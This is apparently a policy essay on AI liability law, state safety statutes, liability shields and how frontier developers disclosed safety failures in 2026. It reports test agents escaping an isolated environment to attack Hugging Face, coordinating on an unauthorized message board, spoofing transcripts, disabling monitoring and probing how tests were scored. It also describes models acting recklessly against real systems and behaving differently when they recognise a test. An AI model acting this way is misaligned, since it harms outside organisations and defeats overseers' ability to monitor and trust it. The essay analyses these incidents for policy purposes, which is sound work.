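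States could no longer require developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. General laws would survive, which should include the negligence law the injured patient would rely on. There could be a gap in coverage, because the bill gives developers a year after enactment to publish a federal framework but sets no delay for blocking the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for preempting state law and lacking a channel for whistleblowers.

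On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed revisions that would also cover incidents a developer *should* have known about. Under the July text, a developer that never read its monitoring logs might never learn enough to trigger the 72-hour deadline. The revisions would remove much of the advantage of not looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico's "inverse negligence" works similarly, penalizing a firm for a problem it would have fixed if it had looked. A court would still have to decide what a reasonable developer would have noticed. The revisions would also do little about the flaw in the hospital example, because it was not yet an incident when the engineers found it.

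### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made promises that they would not be fined for breaking. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29.

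The accord could bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and without waiting for Congress. But if a company hires a lenient auditor or misses the deadline, it has broken only a voluntary commitment. California could still fine a large developer for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which might include falsely claiming to have kept such a promise.

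## What have frontier developers disclosed, and what followed?

Frontier developers have publicly disclosed many of their own safety failures since 2025, largely by choice. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and developers send the incident reports it requires to state officials, not the public.

Some of these disclosures concerned criminals who misused a model. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith 2025, in Fortune). Anthropic publishes such accounts regularly, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These reports are fairly easy for a developer to publish because the developer caught the criminals. In the summer of 2026, developers had the more embarrassing task of explaining that their own models had attacked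 outside organizations during tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.) The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

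OpenAI chose to make this announcement, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI probably could not have kept it secret for long. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would disclose a failure nobody else had noticed.

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intend (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). The acknowledgment seems to imply that OpenAI already knew about the posts. If so, it kept quiet until outsiders found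 them.

OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to a report by the journalist Alex Heath quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment." For a developer competing with others, a two-week delay could easily cost more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

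### What METR could check

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had planned to spend two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after the data they first received proved too limited.

The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer that keeps complete logs may therefore still have an inaccurate record of what its agents did.

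OpenAI set important limits on the inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident, July 7 to 13. The investigators could not question the model most responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had to use another OpenAI model to read many of the transcripts, and at least one of its summaries understated an agent's deception. OpenAI could also redact the report, although it states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

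The inquiry is good evidence about what happened that week, but it can't show how often OpenAI's agents had misbehaved at other times.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company found the incidents by reviewing its own test transcripts, and encourages other developers to do the same. The test instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

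This is better evidence of honest safety practice than OpenAI's announcement, because Anthropic went looking for incidents. But its search of about 141,000 transcripts was incomplete. In August, before METR's outside investigation had reached any findings, Anthropic was assembling files to share with METR when it found more tests with internet access, among them a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four.

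Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. On September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued its tasks recklessly. It blamed the earlier mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The state laws' exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith matters because a law that punished every such mistake would give developers a reason to delay disclosure.

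The repairs seem to have helped, but not enough. Anthropic added new safety tests, closer monitoring and stricter requirements for outside partners that run tests. It also re-created features of the incidents in a simulation, where Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its target as simulated.

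Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own testing of Mythos 5 and reported on August 4.

### The legal consequences

Regulators and private groups responded within months.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Target | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit | OpenAI | California's computer crime law |
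| October 14 | FTC, by demanding documents | Anthropic and OpenAI | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| October 14 | Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI | Mostly harm to ChatGPT's users |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | California's Unfair Competition Law |
| November 16 | California's Attorney General | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |

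The September suit relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit," according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Anthropic's search did not protect it from being sued. The November 12 suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is against Anthropic and four competitors. The complaint also lists later news reports about Claude, including one about a false tip to Philadelphia's police. Anthropic may not have searched the transcripts of such episodes, or may have judged them less serious than the four it disclosed.

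### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, based his suit on laws that long predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with the public's safety or use of property. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), Bonta's main claims are that developing such capable models without adequate safeguards was unfair, that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, and that its agents' attacks were a nuisance to the owners of the systems they entered.

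SB 53 is not among the claims in Vinyas's summary. Yet Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI did not implement the monitoring its own safety framework called for. That looks like the kind of breach SB 53 punishes. One possible reason to prefer the older laws is that they also cover unsafe conduct, which SB 53 does not punish by itself.

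The older laws may also lead to larger payments. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these episodes as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took in the attack, they would total about $88 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices in question and change how it operates, which could cost far more than either figure.

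Much of Bonta's case relies on information from OpenAI, including the figure of 80. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. He also cites a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

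A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that OpenAI should publish less. The risk of withholding seems greatest for general research, which a company can easily keep to itself and which can help other developers avoid the same problem. It seems lower for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim would have known about it whatever OpenAI published.

But silence has not protected OpenAI either. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with his office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If a court accepts Bonta's account, it would be punishing OpenAI partly for withholding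 information, which would give other developers a reason to be more open with regulators.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC's investigation could create a similar conflict. Its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI are about 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and it has warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

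A company that has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts has more to hand over than one that hasn't, much as the Coors brewery's environmental review gave Colorado grounds to fine it. But this does not show that Anthropic's disclosures caused the extra attention. Curi notes that Anthropic had predicted disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC says people at other AI companies have also received demands to testify.

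Because the FTC is looking for deception, its investigation may also encourage companies to promise less, as the state rules on false statements can.

By early December 2026, no court had decided any of the suits in the table, and the oldest had been filed less than ten weeks earlier. The consequences for the companies could still range from legal fees to a court order that changes how they train models.

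### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, but it argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous.

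This dispute illustrates the problem with vague promises. OpenAI wrote the framework and was also the first to interpret it, and the ambiguous wording let it argue that it had not broken its word. The Midas Project can publicize its reading but cannot enforce it, because only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. The dispute also shows one benefit of making developers publish frameworks, because without the document, outsiders would have had no specific commitment to compare with the release.

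### Evaluators inside the companies

Publishing a framework doesn't let outsiders see whether a company follows it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), for example, states that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Those answers made METR more confident in its results, but they came from the company under evaluation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators more access. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the summer's incidents covers transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can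 require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

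These arrangements should make it harder to ignore a suspicious result. An evaluator with an employee's access could see that two engineers had twice watched a model drop its refusals, and could ask why nobody had investigated. But the comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's authority, because examiners work for a government agency that can compel a bank to cooperate, while METR has access because Anthropic granted it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also hesitate to embarrass the developer, even if the developer never asks it to change its report.

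The redaction rights may do little harm if evaluators can tell readers when a redaction matters, as METR did in August. A delay could do more harm if other developers release models with the same flaw before the public learns of it.

### When a model notices the test

Even an independent evaluator may get misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a hypothetical model takes a harmful action in 30% of ordinary situations but only 2% of those it recognizes as tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of 16% if it recognizes half of the tests, and 4.8% if a later version recognizes 90% of them. The later version would look more than three times as safe, even though it behaves the same in ordinary use.

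Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model can come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, so a developer may in good faith publish a reassuring result that is wrong.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. They might behave better in a real system, but they might also mistake one for a simulation, as Mythos 5 seemed to do. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

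Evaluators can look for signs of this problem in a model's written reasoning, but that evidence is not fully reliable either. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that its actions might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit or disguise their reasoning. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as the company later found in its records.

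### The failures nobody has disclosed

This record leaves out failures that no one found or that a developer found and kept to itself. Hugging Face could report an attack on its own servers, and researchers could read the posts on a public wiki. The engineers' discovery in the hospital example has no outside victim or public trace, so it would be much less likely to become known. Like the pilots' reports to NASA, the known cases probably overrepresent failures that outsiders could see.

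Bonta says that OpenAI told his office about more than 80 losses of control but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Anthropic's search found four serious incidents. The difference between these counts is not a reliable measure of the models' relative safety, because the companies may have counted different things, run different tests and searched with different thoroughness.

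## What liability shields have been proposed for AI developers?

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to protect AI developers from lawsuits, usually in return for publishing documents or passing a private certifier's checks. None of the proposals below to block injured people's claims has become law. The Texas law in the table protects developers only from the state's own penalties.

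| Proposal | What the developer does | What it gets | When the protection fails | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Earns a certificate from a licensed private body | Immunity for harm done by users | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Helped inspire SB 813 |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Gets its model certified | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct | Amended |
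| California SB 813, May 2025 | Gets its model certified | Presumption of reasonable care | Contrary evidence | Stopped in committee |
| California SB 813, final version | Chooses whether to have an audit | The audit counts as relevant evidence | – | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes a safety protocol and a report | Immunity for the largest disasters | Intent or recklessness | Not passed |
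| Federal RISE Act | Publishes documents about its model | Immunity for errors when professionals use it | Recklessness, willful misconduct, some late updates | Not passed |
| Texas's AI law | Finds its own violation, for example by testing | Defense to state penalties | – | In force |

### Ball's case for private certifiers

Under Ball's framework, government-licensed private bodies would write the safety standards and would audit and certify the developers that choose to join. A body could revoke a developer's certificate, and the government could revoke the license of a body that, for example, ignored violations.

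Ball argues that tort law deals poorly with misuse by users. A general-purpose model has far more uses than its developer can foresee, which makes the vague standard of "reasonable care" even harder to plan for. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, a jury sees the injured patient but not the security staff who used the same coding ability to protect other hospitals. A certifier could weigh both the harm and the benefit, and could tell the developer before release what it must do.

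Negligence law already limits this problem. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* lists causation and foreseeability among the defenses still available in California after AB 316, so a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular misuse. Ball's shield would matter most where the misuse was foreseeable and the developer was careless about it, which is also where the patient's claim is strongest. The criminal usually can't pay for the harm, but the developer can, and it can also change the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest a shield limited to misuse that best practice could not have prevented. This would avoid much of the difficulty, but somebody would still have to decide what best practice was.

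Certifiers might also compete for clients by lowering their standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyzes a bill similar to Ball's proposal. Under Ball's proposal, the government could revoke a lenient certifier's license. That threat may be weak in practice, since the FTC took about two decades to remove its first certifier of children's apps.

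Ball calls a federal standard shielding developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind, according to a news report excerpted in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. In California, however, the industry's trade groups opposed a liability shield that a legislator offered them.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

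McNerney, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 813 with backing from Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Ball helped come up with the idea and later became a policy fellow at Fathom. Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers.

The March 2025 version of the bill required California's Attorney General to designate at least one private certifier. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defense except in cases of intentional misconduct. This protection was broader than in Ball's proposal, which excludes reckless and grossly negligent developers and covers only harm done by users.

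The defense also covered companies that only used a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee adds that such a company would be better off not examining the software, because what it learned might help prove that it had acted intentionally.

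A coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that the defense would still apply even if the Attorney General was already trying to remove the certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary because a company can already tell a jury that it met a good standard. They saw no reason why meeting a poor standard should defeat a claim.

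The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also opposed the bill. The Chamber wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "heightened care" and objected to excluding industry from the certifiers. So the companies that stood to gain from the shield would not accept its certifiers, at least in this form.

In April 2025, McNerney responded to these objections by agreeing to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers. Admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome the presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), so it would probably have changed few results. The committee stopped the bill on May 23, according to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025).

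In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that the type of legal protection would change, but he still expected companies to get some. The January 2026 version of the bill contained no shield. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the presumption disappeared when McNerney rewrote the bill to create a state commission on AI standards. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) reports that TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it included immunity, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives."

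Neither McNerney nor Fathom seems to have explained publicly why the presumption was dropped, but the lists of supporters and opponents suggest that it lost the bill allies without winning over the industry. In 2025, only Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. By July 2026, nine other organizations supported it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer listed the Consumer Attorneys as an opponent, though it still listed TechNet.

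### What the enacted law does in court

The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1, 2027. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers do not have to use one. A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

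Committee amendments in July added the law's only sentence on lawsuits over harm from AI. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." The hospital patient's case would therefore go to a jury even if the developer had passed an audit. The developer could tell the jury about passing, and the patient could reply that the audit didn't test for the flaw.

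A court would probably have admitted this evidence anyway, as the Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025, so the sentence mostly prevents future arguments over whether an audit settles the matter. The law also does not keep the audit's findings from the patient's lawyers, so a developer that expects an audit to find problems may prefer not to have one. SB 813 offers no reward for taking that risk.

Other states are trying the same approach. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program for IVOs in 2026, and TechNet mentions a similar proposal in Ohio.

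### Illinois's shield for the largest disasters

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. The bill would have protected AI developers from liability only for "critical harms," meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). These included harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone make.

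To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could skip the publishing requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Large developers already had to publish similar documents under California's SB 53, and those selling models in Europe had to follow the EU's rules. The bill would therefore have protected many of them in return for things they were already doing.

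The threshold also meant that a developer could owe less for injuring more people. A developer that carelessly released a model that seriously injured 99 people, with losses averaging $3 million each, could owe them $297 million. If the same carelessness injured one more person, the developer would owe nothing. The single patient in the hospital example could still have sued under SB 3444, but a hundred patients injured in the same attack might not have been able to. Ball suggests nearly the opposite design, with full protection below a threshold and little or none above it.

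The threat of damages can deter a developer that is able to pay them. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that Anthropic was about to raise money in May 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion. A company worth that much could pay for a $1 billion disaster many times over. One might still defend such a shield by arguing that a developer could not pay for a much larger disaster. This judgment-proof problem is real, but it is a reason to add other rules, since removing liability would also remove what deterrence remains.

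Gabriel Weil, the law professor whose work on AI liability appears earlier, told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible," because developers would get nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the test of intent or recklessness. She said that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved.

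The recklessness test also leaves the two engineers' employer worse off for having noticed the flaw. If managers knew that the model had twice dropped its refusals and released it without further testing, a jury might call that reckless. If nobody had looked for flaws, the release would be careless at most, and the shield would still protect the company. Ball's framework and the RISE Act have the same weakness, though Ball's framework might not protect a developer that made no serious effort to look, because it has an exception for gross negligence.

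Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." OpenAI testified for the bill in April, and a spokesperson told Wired that the company supported its approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. In May, however, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. Some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

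This explanation is hard to accept in full. The bill did contain provisions on national standards, such as one ending the act if federal law came to overlap with it. But the shield was its main provision, and according to Transformer, its sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI." Whatever the reason for the change, OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the Illinois law that requires audits, before it passed the legislature in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, sees a similar change in how the company negotiated over a California chatbot law that September.

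SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. On May 22 it went back to the Assignments Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

### The RISE Act's narrower bargain

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a federal bill in June 2025 that would shield AI developers from liability only for errors made while a professional is using their product to serve a client. The professional must have a license, owe the client a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. Doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers would qualify. A criminal attacking a hospital would not, so the bill would not affect a patient's claim against the developer over such an attack.

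The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing its product. The model card describes the model's training data, test methods, performance, limits and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer may withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each omission in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses.

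These conditions require more than SB 3444 did, and they give the information to professionals who can act on it. A doctor who reads that a model misjudges drug doses for children can stop using it for children. The public can do much less with a report on the risk of biological weapons. Professionals may also avoid products with alarming documentation, which gives the developer a commercial reason to improve those products.

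The developer loses its immunity if it was reckless or committed willful misconduct. It can also lose immunity by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode." If a developer discovers on June 1 that its model sometimes gives ten times the right dose, it has until July 1 to publish an update describing the problem. If a patient receives an overdose on June 20, the developer is still immune unless it was reckless. If the developer misses the deadline and a patient receives an overdose on July 10, the developer loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the injury, perhaps because the doctor would have read the update and checked the dose.

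This rule gives the developer a strong reason to publish faults it knows about but a weaker reason to look for them, since the 30 days start only when it discovers one. The rule also does not require a repair, so a developer that publishes the dosing fault on time but does not fix it keeps its immunity, unless a court decides that this was reckless.

The patient could still sue the doctor, who would have to defend their own use of the model. But if the doctor used the model carefully and had no way to notice the error, the patient might recover nothing. The bill makes this more likely by defining errors to include false answers that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm. The immunity would also override state law, apart from claims such as fraud, so a state could not restore its residents' claims.

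Congress has not passed the bill.

### Texas's defense for firms that find their own violations

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime. The state's Attorney General enforces it, and injured people cannot sue under it. A developer has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, through feedback, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognized standard. One such standard is the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

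People often describe this protection as a reward for following NIST's framework, but its requirement that the developer have discovered the violation is more unusual. Looking for problems therefore helps the developer in court, whereas under Section 512 it can leave a host worse off. The act also protects a developer from the state's penalties when somebody else uses its system in a banned way, which resembles the protection for misuse that Ball proposes.

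Texas's defense probably has little effect on frontier developers. The act's main bans require intent, and a developer that found a dangerous flaw by testing would rarely have intended it. The act's defenses also do not apply to the patient's negligence claim. The design would be more useful in a law that penalized careless releases.

### What would a shield be worth today?

A shield against misuse claims could be valuable now, because people are already bringing them. Transformer mentions a suit in which the family of a school shooting victim alleges that ChatGPT told the shooter how to use a firearm and when an attack would cause the most casualties. If OpenAI had held a certificate under Ball's framework, the company could have ended the case unless the family showed something worse than ordinary carelessness.

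AB 316 applies to companies that develop, modify or use AI. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, gives misdiagnosis and defamation as examples of the harms it covers. The law removes one defense but creates no new liability, and developers can still contest causation and foreseeability. It is not yet known how such cases will end. JD Supra expects companies to rely more on records of testing and monitoring to prove they took care. If courts respond well to those records, careful developers will have less need for a liability shield, and careless ones will be more likely to want it. TRUSTe's privacy seal seems to have attracted the wrong applicants in the same way.

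Several bills would increase developers' liability. EPIC (2026) testified in May for Illinois's H.B. 5044, which would classify chatbots as products and allow strict liability for the harm they cause. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would make developers liable in more cases. In April, Munis described a version of what became SB 315 that would have made developers liable if their models caused children severe emotional distress, injury or death. The law as passed gives injured people no new right to sue. Florida's Attorney General, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University, wants heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots contribute to crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

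The broadest of these proposals is the federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would cover financial and psychological injury, which negligence law covers only narrowly, and limit developers' use of terms of service to escape liability. The Act would make the patient's case easier, because she could argue that the model's design was defective in dropping its refusals so easily. She would still have to prove that the defect led to her injury, and a court might still ask whether a safer design had been reasonably available.

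These bills would not make every shield more valuable. Suppose a developer faces claims worth $200 million and expects to lose 40% of them, or $80 million. A $5 million certificate that brings full immunity would leave the developer $75 million better off. If the certificate brings only a weak presumption of reasonable care, which lowers expected losses to 38% of the claims, it would save $4 million, less than it costs.

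Now suppose a strict liability law raises the developer's losses to 70% of claims, or $140 million. Full immunity would then be worth $135 million after the cost of the certificate. The presumption would be worth nothing, because a strictly liable developer has to pay even if it took reasonable care.

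## How can a shield and a penalty be combined?

A law can shield a firm from one legal consequence while keeping or adding another. The EU, for example, shields websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts but fines them for careless procedures. It also shields companies in supervised AI trials from fines, though they can still be sued. Whether a firm still has a reason to look for dangers depends on which consequence the law removes and what the firm must do to earn that protection.

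### Penalties that start small

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose that regulators begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a firm refuses to cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid, with most cases ending at the wide base, where the regulator explains the rule and asks the firm to comply. A firm that keeps refusing gets a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal prosecution, and finally loses its license. The regulator moves back down the pyramid once the firm complies.

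The base of the pyramid works like a safe harbor, because a firm that repairs a problem when asked avoids the fine. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing every breach breeds resentment, but that firms soon exploit a regulator that only persuades. A severe sanction at the top makes the persuasion credible even if the regulator rarely uses it. The Clean Air Act facilities that Short and Toffel studied responded better to close monitoring than to explicit threats, which gives this some support.

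However, the regulator has to notice each refusal. If it catches one hidden violation in ten, a developer will commit about 20 on average by the time the regulator catches the second. A dangerous model could also do irreversible harm before the regulator gets past the first warning. The pyramid is therefore better suited to correcting a vague safety framework than to stopping a model that can attack hospitals.

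A regulator that deals repeatedly with the same few firms may also come to favor their interests, which is known as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same power to take firms to court. Under those rules, the Midas Project could have tried to enforce its reading of OpenAI's framework instead of only publicizing it. But developers might tell the regulator less if they knew that advocacy groups would also see the information.

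### Fining the procedure or forgiving the fine

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that hosts users' posts can be held liable for an illegal post only if it knows about the post and fails to act quickly, much as under Section 512. The act adds separate duties, such as giving people a way to report illegal content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the serious risks their services create, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for a yearly independent audit. A platform that neglects these duties can be fined even if it is not liable for any particular post.

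*Cox v. Sony* exposed a weakness in Section 512, whose duties matter only as conditions of a safe harbor. European rules avoid this weakness because a platform would still have to complete its risk assessment even if courts stopped holding hosts liable altogether.

The European Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Outsiders could see all of these failures, so the fine is weak evidence that the act gets platforms to look honestly for risks that only they can see.

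The EU AI Act does roughly the reverse for companies in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act for violations, though it remains liable to anyone its experiment injures. The company can therefore show the authority a system it has doubts about without risking a fine, but an authority that gave bad advice may be slow to admit it.

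There is little evidence yet on how well sandboxes work, because the act originally gave member states until August 2026 to open them. A sandbox would also have come too late for the developer in the hospital example, whose engineers noticed the flaw two weeks before release.

### Limited liability with compulsory insurance

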